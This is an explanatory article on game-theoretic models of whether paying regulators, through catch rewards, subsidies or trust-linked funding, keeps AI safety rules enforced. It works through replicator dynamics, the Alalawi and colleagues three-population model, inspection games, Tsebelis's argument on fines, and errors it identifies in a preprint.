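# Rewards and subsidies for regulators: do they change whether AI safety rules are enforced?

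## Who enforces AI safety rules, and what it means to reward them

A safety rule deters AI companies only if someone checks whether they follow it and acts when they do not. Checking takes money and skilled people, and whoever does it also has interests to protect, such as a budget, a reputation and perhaps a next job. Economists, lawyers and game theorists have therefore asked whether paying the checker makes enforcement more likely, and what form the payment should take.

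People distrusted enforcers long before AI. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced this distrust to the Roman author Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards couldn't be trusted either. Plato had written in *The Republic* that it was absurd to suppose a city's guardians would need watching. Formal models of AI regulation mostly start from Juvenal's assumption that enforcers can't be trusted.

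AI also makes enforcement expensive. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust AI Regulation?* that enforcement could mean auditing source code, training runs and training data, or following up consumer complaints. Testing the largest models takes scarce computing hardware and AI specialists, so a public body that wants to test them has to compete for both with the companies it oversees. Agencies also lack the authority to see inside opaque algorithmic systems and to impose penalties large enough to deter, according to Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026). Rewarding a regulator cannot do much if it has no legal right to inspect the systems it oversees.

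### Four parties, and two ways for enforcement to fail

The government sets the rules and decides how the regulator earns its money. The regulator, which can be a public agency or a licensed private body such as an auditor, checks companies and acts on violations. The developer builds AI systems and chooses whether to comply. The user decides whether to trust a system enough to adopt it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) treats developers as self-interested actors whose goals may differ from those of the other groups, and the same holds for regulators. A government may save money by handing enforcement to private firms, Alalawi and colleagues note, but it takes on a principal-agent problem, in which the firm acts on the government's behalf while pursuing its own profit.

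The regulator can either enforce the rules, which means paying to check for and punish violations, or shirk and save that cost.

Suppose a national AI inspectorate receives $20 million a year, whatever it finds. Its director is deciding whether to spend $2 million on an in-depth examination of a new model. If the model passes, she has spent a tenth of her budget and has no finding to show the ministry. If it fails, she faces a lawsuit, which will add to the cost. If she skips the examination, she loses nothing this year, and any harm may surface only after she has left. She also knows that the developer has hired two of her former deputies, both with a reputation for lenient reviews.

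That invented case mixes two failures. Passivity is failure to enforce because the regulator loses more by enforcing than it gains. The lawsuit and the $2 million are enough to produce it, even if the developer does nothing. Capture is failure to enforce because the regulated company rewards leniency with money, jobs or repeat business. The deputies' new jobs are an example of capture. Private regulators face a similar incentive, since developers are likely to pay more to a regulator they expect to evaluate them favourably, as Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) anticipate in *Both Eyes Open*.

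Passive and captured regulators look alike from outside, since both carry out few inspections and impose few penalties, but they respond differently to money. A passive director has too little incentive to enforce, and the shortfall is roughly known, so a payment that depends on enforcement and exceeds her costs can close it. A captured director can also gain from the developer by being lenient. If a lenient review lets the developer launch a month early, and that month is worth $30 million to it, the developer can afford to offer more than a reward that would have been ample against passivity alone.

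### Kinds of reward

"Rewarding regulators" can refer to quite different arrangements:

- A flat grant is funding that the regulator receives whether or not it enforces, like the inspectorate's $20 million. Bova and colleagues consider a version in which the government pays private regulators a fixed sum for each company they oversee. If the government cannot tell a diligent regulator from an idle one, both collect the same sum and the idle one has lower costs.
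- An enforcement subsidy is a payment for observed checking, whatever the checks find: so much per model evaluation, say, or per inspector-day. It makes diligence cheaper, provided that the government can distinguish a real evaluation from a form with the boxes ticked.
- A catch reward, or bounty, is a payment made only when the regulator finds a violation. It has an obvious appeal for a treasury, which spends nothing on regulators that find nothing, and it gives regulators a reason to build better detection tools.
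- A vigilant incentive, the name that Bova and colleagues gave to their own proposal, goes to every regulator, and a regulator loses it if someone shows that it missed a violation. That someone has to exist, so the government must keep its own capacity to monitor developers.
- Funding can also follow public trust. In the set-up that Alalawi and colleagues use, the regulator's income arrives only if users adopt AI. Under conditional trust, where users adopt AI only if they know that the regulator enforces, a regulator with a bad record loses that income. If users adopt without looking at the record, the money comes in either way.

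In a similar arrangement, the people who comply with the rules pay for enforcement. Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, give the examples of tax administration, fare inspection funded by ticket revenue, and monitoring of fishing rules funded by licence fees. Such an agency has the most to spend when almost everyone complies, and its budget shrinks as cheating spreads and more enforcement is needed.

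One way to compare such schemes is to ask how much the regulator earns when all developers comply, and how much of that it would lose if it then stopped checking. Under a flat grant, it earns the full amount and would keep all of it even if it stopped checking.

It also matters who receives the money. A bonus goes to the inspector personally, while a larger agency budget pays for staff and equipment and raises the agency's standing. Private lawyers commonly take a percentage of what they recover, which gives them a reason to seek large sums. Public enforcers draw salaries but pursue large penalties too, and *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Lemos and Minzner, 2014) addresses why by looking at the incentives of the institution instead of the individual. One such incentive is the revolving fund, an account that takes in the proceeds of enforcement and pays for more of it. DeMuth and Greve (2016)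 report that American regulatory agencies rely to an unprecedented extent on money that the legislature did not appropriate, and that many now finance themselves, though they call their own account "sketchy and tentative" because reliable data are scarce. An agency budget is also a looser incentive than a bonus because a legislature that sees an agency bringing in money can cancel the reward by cutting the agency's ordinary grant by the same amount.

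### Payoffs, equilibria and stability

Most formal work on these schemes uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what others choose. A strategy is a course of action a party can take, such as enforcing or shirking. A payoff is what a party ends up with, in money or another unit of benefit, once everyone has chosen.

In this example with invented numbers, a regulator receives a flat grant of 4 and spends 1 if it enforces the rules. A developer earns 4 from its product and spends 1 if it complies. A developer that breaks the rules pays a penalty of 3 if the regulator enforces them. Each cell of the table gives the regulator's payoff, then the developer's.

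| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator enforces | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Regulator shirks | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that no party has any incentive to change its own. In the top left cell, the regulator enforces and the developer complies. The developer has no reason to change, since violating would lower its payoff from 3 to 1, but the regulator can raise its own from 3 to 4 by shirking. That puts them in the bottom left cell, where the developer notices that nobody is checking and violates to save the cost of compliance. They are then in the bottom right cell, the game's only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Calling this an equilibrium does not mean that the outcome is good.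 The regulator and developer do best there because the table leaves out the users who bear the harm.

A state is stable if the system returns to it after a few actors deviate. Suppose a hundred regulators all enforce, and each changes its behaviour only by copying another. With no shirker to copy, they will go on enforcing indefinitely, so the state is at rest. But it is unstable: if one regulator shirks, it earns 4 while its peers earn 3, so shirking spreads by copying and enforcement breaks down. Even a Nash equilibrium can be unstable if a deviator would earn exactly as much as everyone else, because nothing then pushes deviators back and their number can drift upwards.

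The state of most interest for AI safety rules is full cooperation, where users trust, developers comply and regulators enforce. A government would want a reward that makes this state stable, so that a lapse by a few regulators or developers corrects itself.

### Copying whoever does better

Evolutionary game theory began in biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price used it in 1973 to analyse conflict between animals. Social scientists now use it to study non-genetic changes in behaviour. The classical analysis assumes that every party knows the odds and works out a best response. Meacci and colleagues, who study tax evasion, object that people know the chance of an audit only vaguely and learn about it largely from those around them. They add that the classical analysis can identify the states consistent with rational choice, but does not explain how a society moves from one state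 to another.

The evolutionary version replaces calculation with a simple rule. From time to time an actor looks at another member of its own group, picked at random, and compares payoffs. If the other did worse, nothing happens. If the other did better, the actor switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this rule leads to the replicator equation, which *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) describes as the infinite-population limit of people copying their peers. For a population of regulators, with *z* as the share that enforces, it reads:

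rate of change of *z* = *z* × (1 − *z*) × (payoff from enforcing − payoff from shirking)

The last factor, the payoff difference, sets the direction of change. Enforcement spreads if its payoff is higher than that of shirking and shrinks if it is lower. The product *z* × (1 − *z*) measures how often an enforcer and a shirker meet. It is zero when all regulators behave alike and largest at an even split. In the table above, the payoff difference is always −1. With 99 per cent of regulators enforcing, the share falls by only about 0.01 per unit of time, so an official watching the system would see very little change at first. At 50 per cent, it falls at a rate of 0.25. The fall from 99 per cent to half takes about 4.6 units of time, and the fall from half to 1 per cent takes the same again.

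Models of AI governance use several of these equations together. Alalawi and colleagues track the shares of users who trust, developers that comply and regulators that enforce. Each actor in such a game represents the average behaviour of a whole population, according to *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). The payoffs link the equations. When a reward depends on what developers do, the gain from enforcing rises or falls with the share of developers that violate the rules, and that share changes in turn with how many regulators enforce.

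This description fits some regulators fairly well. Bova and colleagues consider a market of private regulators, and their calculations use 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Nobody in that market knows yet how hard a new technology is to evaluate, so it is reasonable to expect firms to experiment a little and otherwise imitate whoever is doing well. Audit firms can see which rivals are growing, and national agencies can watch each other too, though more slowly.

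Imitating successful strategies has known weaknesses. A strategy may do well only because of the current mix of strategies, and lose its advantage once many have adopted it. Copying also can't spread a strategy that nobody is using, so modellers often let actors occasionally try something at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the method is safest where the payoff is measurable and people always want more of it, as with money. An audit firm's profit meets that description, but a public agency's mixture of budget, prestige and duty is much harder to put on one scale. The encyclopedia also reports the complaint that models of this sort answer only "how possibly" questions, meaning they show that a process could produce some behaviour but not whether it did.

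Evolutionary models fit worst when the regulator is a single national agency that answers to a statute. *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance in a Spatial Evolutionary Game Model* (2018) uses 10,000 firms and 10,000 auditors to avoid the noise that comes with small numbers. No country has anything like that many AI regulators. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) nevertheless treats government regulators as a population, and starts its simulations with 20 to 80 per cent of them regulating. A lone agency has no peers at home to copy, the law may oblige it to inspect, and its officials cannot keep what they save by not inspecting. It may also look further ahead than an imitator would. Bova and colleagues concede a similar point about the largest AI companies, and call the evolutionary method a useful first approximation. They also solve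 their model in the classical way, with a regulator that foresees how developers will react to its choice. For a lone agency, we can still read *z* as the proportion of cases in which it enforces, and suppose that it learns from its own experience when enforcing is worthwhile. The payoffs then keep their meaning, but the speed of change, and perhaps the path, would depend on how the agency learns.

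## Why paying regulators for catches does not keep everyone cooperating

A catch reward pays out only while there are violators to catch. If every developer complies, a regulator that keeps checking still bears the cost but collects no reward. Alalawi and colleagues built this into a model with three populations: users, developers and regulators (preprint March 2024, published in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in January 2026). In the model, a catch reward can get regulators to start enforcing, and developers then start complying, but no catch reward, however large, makes full cooperation stable.

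### Who earns what

Each encounter in the model involves one user, one developer and one regulator, each picked at random from their population. A user who does not trust the AI system declines to use it. Nine quantities determine the payoffs, and the last column gives the values used in the preprint's calculations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | user's benefit from adopting a safe system | 4 |
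| ε | fraction of b_U that the user gets from an unsafe system | 0.01, −0.5 or −1 |
| b_P | developer's income when the user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | developer's extra cost of complying | 0.5 |
| *u* | punishment of a developer caught violating | 1.5 |
| b_R | regulator's funding, which arrives only when the user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | regulator's cost of making rules and detecting violations | 0.5, or 5 in some runs |
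| *v* | regulator's cost of punishing a violator | 0.5 |
| b_fo | catch reward | varied, with b_fo − *v* = 1.5 in one set of runs |

The parameter ε is the fraction of a safe system's benefit that a user gets from an unsafe one. At ε = 1 the two are equally good, and at 0.5 the unsafe system gives half the benefit. Below zero, the unsafe system harms the user. If b_U is 4 and ε is −0.5, a user who adopts an unsafe system ends up 2 worse off than one who declines.

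The next table gives the payoffs for all eight combinations of choices. The catch reward, in brackets, appears in only one of them.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusts | complies | enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| trusts | complies | shirks | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| trusts | violates | enforces | ε × b_U | b_P − *u* | b_R − c_R − *v* (+ b_fo) |
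| trusts | violates | shirks | ε × b_U | b_P | b_R |
| declines | complies | enforces | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
| declines | complies | shirks | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| declines | violates | enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| declines | violates | shirks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, a regulator that enforces the rules catches every violator whose product the user adopts and never punishes a developer that complied. Punishment comes too late to help the user, who gets ε × b_U from an unsafe system whether or not the regulator enforces. The developer loses *u*, but the regulator receives none of that money and has to pay *v* to impose the punishment.

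In the first two rows, where the user trusts and the developer complies, the regulator receives b_R whether it enforces or shirks. With the values above, it earns 3.5 if it enforces and 4 if it shirks, so when all developers comply, a regulator saves 0.5 by no longer checking.

### Without a reward, shirking always pays more

Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers that comply and *z* the share of regulators that enforce. To find out whether enforcing pays, we subtract the payoff from shirking from the payoff from enforcing in each situation that a regulator can meet, and weight each difference by how often the situation arises:

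- The user trusts and the developer complies in a share *x* × *y* of encounters. Enforcing costs the regulator c_R and changes nothing else, so the difference is −c_R.
- The user trusts and the developer violates in a share *x* × (1 − *y*). The regulator also has to pay for the punishment, which makes the difference −c_R − *v*.
- The user declines in a share 1 − *x*. The difference is −c_R whatever the developer does.

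The weighted sum is:

regulator's gain from enforcing = −c_R − *x* × (1 − *y*) × *v*

Neither term can be positive, and c_R is above zero, so the regulator always does better by shirking. Each violation that an enforcing regulator catches lowers its payoff by a further *v*.

The punishment *u* does not appear in the formula. A legislature could raise it from 1.5 to 1,500 without changing the regulator's gain at all, and if heavier penalties led to longer court cases, *v* would rise and the gain would fall further. Punishment does matter to the developer:

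developer's gain from complying = *u* × *x* × *z* − c_P

But *u* is multiplied by *z*, the share of regulators that enforce. When all users trust and *u* is 1.5, complying is the better strategy only if more than a third of regulators enforce. Raising *u* to 15 lowers that threshold to one in thirty. Since regulators keep abandoning enforcement, *z* eventually falls below any threshold of this kind.

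Users respond to what developers do:

user's gain from trusting = b_U × (*y* + ε × (1 − *y*))

If ε is positive, users gain by adopting even when every system is unsafe. If ε is negative, they gain only when enough developers comply, which means more than a third at ε = −0.5 and more than half at ε = −1. If an unsafe system could do users nine times as much harm as a safe one would do them good, more than 90 per cent of developers would have to comply.

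Without a reward, regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Everyone ends up using unsafe AI if ε is positive, and nobody uses AI if ε is negative. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments cannot reach the outcome they want, however severely the law punishes developers, if nobody can tell a diligent regulator from one that cuts corners.

### The reward vanishes when everyone complies

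The first remedy they consider is a catch reward, b_fo, for a regulator that catches a violator whose product the user has adopted. It changes a single row of the payoff table, and the regulator's gain becomes:

regulator's gain from enforcing = −c_R + *x* × (1 − *y*) × (b_fo − *v*)

A regulator's net gain from enforcing the rules can be positive. Suppose that all users trust, that the cost of checking, c_R, is 0.5, and that the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5. When half of developers violate the rules, an enforcing regulator gains 0.25. When a tenth violate them, it loses 0.35, because it still pays for checking but rarely finds a violation. The regulator gains from enforcing only while more than a third of developers violate the rules.

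At full cooperation, *x*, *y* and *z* all equal 1. Nobody violates the rules, so regulators have no catches to be paid for. The factor 1 − *y* is zero, which makes the reward term zero however large b_fo is, and the regulator's gain is −c_R.

A stability analysis leads to the same conclusion more formally. It uses the Jacobian matrix, which describes how each share's rate of change responds to a small change in any share. Its eigenvalues are the growth rates of small deviations from a state. The state is stable if all of them are negative, because deviations then die out, and unstable if any is positive.

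In this model the eigenvalues have a simple meaning at any state where each population behaves uniformly. There is one for each population, and it equals what the first member to deviate would gain. At full cooperation they are:

- −b_U for users, since a user who stops trusting gives up the benefit of a safe system;
- c_P − *u* for developers, which is negative as long as the punishment exceeds the cost of complying;
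- +c_R for regulators, since a regulator that stops checking saves the cost of checking.

The third is positive, so the state is unstable. The reward b_fo appears in none of them. If users and developers keep cooperating but 1 per cent of regulators start to shirk, copying raises the share of shirkers to half in about 9 units of time.

The preprint's abstract describes this first remedy as governments being able to "recognise and reward regulators that do a good job". The payment in the model is narrower. It rewards regulators only for catching violations, so a regulator that deters every violation receives nothing, even though it has done the best job possible.

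In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, the obstacle to full cooperation is that the regulator's extra income depends entirely on violations, not the number of groups. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* also models three groups: users, companies and regulators. With weak regulatory incentives, all 64 of its simulated starting points led to a non-cooperative outcome, but full cooperation became attainable once two of its incentive coefficients were in balance.

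### How enforcement comes and goes

The table below helps identify what replaces full cooperation if it cannot last. For five of the eight uniform states, it lists what the first member of each population to deviate would gain. Where ε does not affect this gain, the value from the preprint's first set of simulations is in brackets. In each of the other three states, users do not trust, and either they would gain by trusting or regulators would gain by shirking, so those states are unstable too.

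| State | A user | A developer | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust, comply, enforce | −b_U (−4) | c_P − *u* (−1) | c_R (+0.5) |
| trust, comply, shirk | −b_U (−4) | c_P (+0.5) | −c_R (−0.5) |
| trust, violate, shirk | −ε × b_U | −c_P (−0.5) | b_fo − *v* − c_R (+1) |
| trust, violate, enforce | −ε × b_U | *u* − c_P (+1) | c_R − (b_fo − *v*) (−1) |
| decline, violate, shirk | ε × b_U | −c_P (−0.5) | −c_R (−0.5) |

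When ε is positive, each of the first four rows has exactly one positive entry, and following these entries leads the system in a cycle. When everyone cooperates, regulators find no violations, so those that stop checking do better than those that continue. Once few regulators check, developers that skip their safety work save money and run little risk. Violations then become common enough that regulators earn more by enforcing, so they start checking again. That makes violating expensive, so developers return to compliance and regulators again have nothing to catch.

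The third row also shows that too small a reward has no effect. If b_fo is less than *v* + c_R, regulators lose money by catching violators even when every developer breaks the rules, so none of them starts enforcing. Users with a positive ε keep adopting unsafe systems.

Alalawi and colleagues call the pattern a "stable limit cycle", a term for a single loop that nearby paths approach. They suggest explaining it by fixing trust at 100 per cent, and doing so gives something slightly different. With the simulation's values, the quantity

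*y* × √(1 − *y*) × √*z* × (1 − *z*)

never changes as the system moves. Each starting point therefore has its own closed loop around a central point, at which two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce, and nothing pulls a system on one loop towards another. The size of the swings depends on the start. If half of developers comply and half of regulators enforce at the outset, compliance swings between about 43 and 86 per cent. If both shares start at 10 per cent, it swings between about 7 and 99.5 per cent, and enforcement between 0.5 and 93 per cent. An observer who arrived at the right moment in that second market would see almost perfect compliance, and might take it as a sign that the rules were working. Regulators would already be giving up.

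Bova and colleagues reach a similar result in a separate model, where auditors choose whether to invest in better auditing tools. If developers adjust their behaviour to the quality of the audits, good auditors have few violations to catch, so a payment that mainly rewards catches discourages them from investing.

### When trust collapses for good

In the loops above, users always trust. The preprint's simulations also let trust vary. They used b_U = 4, c_P = 0.5, *u* = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and b_fo − *v* = 1.5. For each of three values of ε, Alalawi and colleagues ran the simulation from two starting points, one with 10 per cent of every population cooperating and one with 50 per cent.

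| ε | Starting from 10 per cent | Starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | trust, compliance and enforcement spread, then regulators stop enforcing | lasting cycle |
| −0.5 | collapse | lasting cycle |
| −1 | collapse | collapse |

In a collapse, users stop adopting AI, developers ignore the safety rules and regulators stop enforcing them.

The formulas for the gains show that, at ε = −0.5, users gain from trusting only if more than a third of developers comply. When only 10 per cent comply at the start, users leave at once. As users leave, developers lose their reason to comply, because punishment threatens only developers whose products people use.

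The run at ε = −1 from a 50 per cent start comes closer to sustaining cooperation. Users break even on trusting when half of developers comply, as they do at the start. But with only half of users trusting and half of regulators enforcing, the expected punishment for a developer that violates the rules is 0.375, less than the compliance cost of 0.5. Compliance therefore falls, trust falls after it, and the system does not recover.

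A larger catch reward would not rescue a market that has already collapsed. The reward, b_fo, does not appear in the last row of the table of deviations because regulators receive it only for products that users adopt. When ε is negative, all three entries in that row are negative, so the collapsed state is stable whatever the reward. A larger reward might still keep some markets from collapsing by getting regulators to act earlier.

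### What happens with a hundred actors in each group

The equations so far treat each population as infinite. Alalawi and colleagues also ran the model with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, where chance plays a part. Actors still copy their peers, but the difference in payoff affects the odds only slightly. At the setting used, an actor has a 51 per cent chance of copying a peer that earns 0.5 more and a 49 per cent chance of copying one that earns 0.5 less. Random experiments are so rare that a new strategy either dies out or takes over its whole population before the next one appears. The populations therefore move between the eight uniform states, and the calculation gives the share of time they spend in each.

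Even this weak pressure works strongly against enforcement when everyone is cooperating. By the preprint's formula, a single shirker among 99 enforcing regulators has about a 4.9 per cent chance of converting them all, compared with 1 per cent for a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage. If all regulators shirk while developers still comply, a lone enforcer has about a 0.035 per cent chance of converting them back, so the shirker is about 140 times more likely to succeed.

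At a low enforcement cost (c_R = 0.5), the results depended on ε. When ε was negative, users never adopted the technology. When it was positive, users came to trust AI whatever regulators did. In that case, a low catch reward led developers to violate the rules and regulators to shirk. With a higher reward, the populations moved among three states: full cooperation, developers complying without enforcement, and developers violating despite enforcement. The higher reward therefore produced some safe development, and the preprint claims no more than that.

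That last result is bleaker than the one for an infinite population, where trust survived in a cycle at ε = −0.5. This is probably because each cycle in the finite version passes through a state in which every developer violates the rules, and users with a negative ε are then better off leaving. In an infinite population, compliance can fall and recover without ever reaching zero.

The team then raised the cost of enforcement to 5, more than the 4 that a regulator receives in funding, to represent a sophisticated technology for which detection tools are hard to build. A regulator facing only violators would now be better off enforcing only if the reward for a catch exceeded 5.5. Non-cooperation remained the main outcome even as the reward rose, and with a negative ε no trust, safety or enforcement emerged. This case may be more relevant to the most advanced AI systems, since testing them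 is expensive and the harm from an unsafe one could far exceed what users gain.

The second remedy is conditional trust, and with cheap enforcement it did produce full cooperation.

### Errors in the preprint

Several statements in the March 2024 preprint are wrong. They do not affect the result that full cooperation is unstable, but they could mislead readers about policy.

The most consequential error concerns the state in which users trust, developers comply and regulators shirk. Alalawi and colleagues list it as stable when ε is negative and c_P is less than *u*, but it is unstable. With no regulator enforcing, a developer that violates saves the cost of complying, so the developers' eigenvalue is +c_P. The preprint lists the state as unstable when ε is positive, and the sign of ε cannot matter where no developer violates. If the state were stable, a government could close its inspectorate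 once developers had learned to comply, and they would keep complying.

Two mistakes concern a mixed equilibrium, in which every population divides between its two strategies. It can exist when ε is negative. Setting all three gains to zero gives:

*x* = c_R × (1 − ε) / (b_fo − *v*)

*y* = −ε / (1 − ε)

*z* = c_P × (b_fo − *v*) / (*u* × c_R × (1 − ε))

This equilibrium requires b_fo to be above *v*, not below it as the preprint states, because otherwise *x* would be negative. The preprint's formula for *z* also omits c_R from the denominator. At ε = −0.5, with the simulation's other values, the correct shares are a half, a third and two thirds. The printed formula gives a third for *z*, but with so few regulators enforcing, developers would lose 0.25 by complying, so this would not be an equilibrium.

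The preprint does not work out whether the mixed equilibrium is stable, and it is not. Each population's gain is zero there, and no population's gain depends on its own share, so all three diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. Their sum, the trace, is zero too. The determinant is a product of positive numbers:

*x*(1 − *x*) × b_U(1 − ε) × *y*(1 − *y*) × *u* × *x* × *z*(1 − *z*) × (1 − *y*) × (b_fo − *v*)

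The three eigenvalues sum to the matrix's trace, which is zero, and multiply to its determinant, which is positive, so one of them must be positive. At ε = −0.5 it is about 0.63. The other two have negative real parts. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, and a small push can lead towards more trust and compliance or towards less, depending on its direction. This fits the simulations, in which the same reward produced a lasting cycle from one starting point and a collapse from another.

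The preprint also mislabels a negative ε as low risk once, in its discussion of expensive enforcement. Everywhere else, a negative ε means that unsafe AI harms its users.

### What the model leaves out

Each actor in the model has only two options, a simplification that Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge. Users cannot choose between rival products, developers cannot move to a country with lighter rules, and regulators cannot check half as thoroughly for half the cost. Allowing partial checks would probably not preserve full cooperation, because when every developer complies, a regulator can always earn slightly more by checking slightly less. *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users deal with the same developer repeatedly and adjust their trust to its record, but it treats regulation as a fixed punishment, and its regulators do not evolve.

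The result assumes that developers break rules only by choice, which makes it look more clear-cut than it would be in practice. Some will break rules by accident, so there will nearly always be something to catch. But if 1 per cent of products were unsafe by accident and checking cost 0.5, the reward would have to exceed the cost of punishing by more than 50 for enforcement to be worthwhile, whereas the simulations used 1.5.

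The model also has no race between developers, although its creators think that competition pushes even safety-minded companies to put capability first. A race would raise the cost of compliance, c_P, because a developer that stops to test its system loses time to its rivals. If c_P rose above *u*, developers would violate even if punishment were certain. If ε were also positive and the catch reward large enough, the model would have a stable state in which regulators enforce and developers violate. Regulators would keep collecting rewards and developers would keep accepting penalties, so enforcement would last without making any product safer.

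*Media and responsible AI governance* adds a fourth population to the model, commentators who can investigate developers or regulators. It rewards regulators in the same way as before, for catching unsafe developers when users adopt. Once all developers comply, that reward is again zero, so any incentive to keep enforcing has to come from elsewhere, such as commentators' reports about regulators.

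These regulators learn by copying one another. When trust collapses, they all lose their funding, and each one's payoff falls from 3.5 at full cooperation to zero, so all of them would have been better off enforcing. But the loss of trust hits enforcers and shirkers alike, so a regulator comparing itself with its peers sees only that shirkers earn 0.5 more today. A single national agency that oversees every developer might reason differently, because shirking would destroy the trust that funds it. That holds only if users leave when AI becomes unsafe. If ε is positive, they stay, and even a far-sighted agency with a catch reward would have no financial reason to keep checking developers that comply.

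## What a larger reward changes: fewer violations, not more enforcement

No catch reward can make full cooperation stable, but a government might still hope that a larger reward would make regulators enforce more often, developers violate less often, or both. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, no regulator enforces until the reward passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, raising the reward further reduces violations but leaves average enforcement unchanged. The explanation comes from an older and simpler model, the inspection game.

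### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one player chooses whether to follow a rule, and the other, the inspector, chooses whether to pay for an inspection. The inspector wants to inspect only if the first player is breaking the rule, and the first player wants to break it only if the inspector isn't inspecting.

The AI model reduces to this game if all users trust. Let *r* = b_fo − *v* be the net reward, which is what a regulator keeps from catching a violator after paying to punish it. As before, c_R is the cost of checking, c_P is the cost of complying and *u* is the punishment. Each cell gives the regulator's payoff relative to its funding, b_R, and then the developer's payoff relative to what it earns by complying.

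| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator enforces | −c_R, 0 | *r* − c_R, c_P − *u* |
| Regulator shirks | 0, 0 | 0, c_P |

If *r* is larger than c_R and *u* is larger than c_P, then in every cell one of the two players would do better by switching actions. The game's only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In a large population, we can read these probabilities as shares, so a one-third probability of violating means that a third of developers violate.

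To find the equilibrium, we look for the point at which neither side has a reason to change:

- A regulator that enforces pays c_R and earns *r* whenever it meets a violator. It breaks even when the violating share is c_R / *r*.
- A developer that violates saves c_P and loses *u* whenever it meets an enforcing regulator. It breaks even when the enforcing share is c_P / *u*.

The regulator's costs and rewards thus determine how many developers violate, and the developer's costs and punishment determine how many regulators enforce. Each side responds to its own incentives, but the other side then adjusts until the response is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a government doubles the reward. Enforcing becomes profitable, so more regulators do it, and developers comply more often. Catches become rarer, and enforcing stops being profitable once violations have fallen by half. The developers' own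 costs and punishment haven't changed, so the share of regulators enforcing that keeps them indifferent between complying and violating is the same as before.

### Why heavier fines lower inspection

The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this reasoning to attack the usual case for heavy penalties. He compared someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. The chance of rain does not depend on how many people stay at home, but the police have less reason to patrol a road on which nobody speeds, so the driver cannot treat the chance of meeting them as fixed. Tsebelis called treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island until he found a footprint.

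A heavier fine for speeding leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged at equilibrium. Police patrol less often instead, because a smaller chance of a larger fine is enough to keep drivers indifferent between speeding and obeying the limit. Tsebelis found the same pattern for policies that make obeying the law more attractive, such as welfare programmes meant to draw people away from crime. He accepts that drivers may slow down for a while after the fine goes up, until the police notice and cut back patrols.

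His examples included regulated industries, where firms replace drivers and the agency replaces the police. He concluded that fines don't affect how often firms comply, and wrote that to change how often they do, "the payoffs to be modified are those of the monitoring agency".

Applied to AI, this argument implies that heavy fines can reduce the need for inspections rather than deter violations. With the values in Alalawi and colleagues' simulations (c_P = 0.5, *u* = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5), a third of developers violate and a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the punishment, *u*, to 3 halves the share of regulators who enforce to a sixth, but a third of developers still violate. The government gets the same compliance from half as many inspections, which matters if inspections need scarce specialists. Tsebelis similarly argues that superiors in a hierarchy can raise rewards and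 penalties to reduce the monitoring they need.

His theorem assumes that the agency prefers to enforce whenever it knows that someone is breaking the law. This assumption is false for a passive regulator, and fines then make no difference because nobody imposes them.

Tsebelis offered only indirect real-world evidence. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. His theorem predicts no effect, but researchers would also see none if penalties had a modest effect and legislators raised them whenever crime rose. He mentioned that possibility himself, as a reason why some studies find more crime where penalties are heavier.

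### The threshold, and what lies beyond it

The table below applies the two break-even formulas to a range of net rewards, with all users trusting and the other values as above. The last column gives the average reward the government pays per encounter, including the 0.5 the regulator spends punishing each violator.

| Net reward *r* | Violating share | Enforcing share | Average reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
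| below 0.5 | all | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 1/100 | 1/3 | 0.17 |

When the net reward is below 0.5, which is the cost of checking, no regulator enforces. Just above that threshold, an average of a third of regulators enforce, but nearly all developers still violate. A government that had just passed the threshold would see inspections and penalties but almost no improvement in product safety. From there, it would have to double the net reward each time it wanted to halve violations.

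A larger reward costs the government less in total (last column), because the number of catches falls faster than the payment per catch rises. Regulators do not gain from a larger reward either, because all of it goes to covering the cost of checking and punishing. At equilibrium, a regulator earns the same on average whether it enforces or shirks. A regulator that shirks earns only its funding of 4, so every regulator averages 4 at any reward in the table.

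The net reward needed to reduce violations to a given level rises in proportion to the regulator's cost of checking, c_R. If c_R is 5, as in the simulations of a sophisticated technology, getting violations down to a sixth takes a net reward of 30.

### Averages over a cycle

When members of a market copy one another, the shares circle around the values in the table without settling there, on a loop whose size depends on where the market started. Violations average the same on large and small loops, so the table is still useful.

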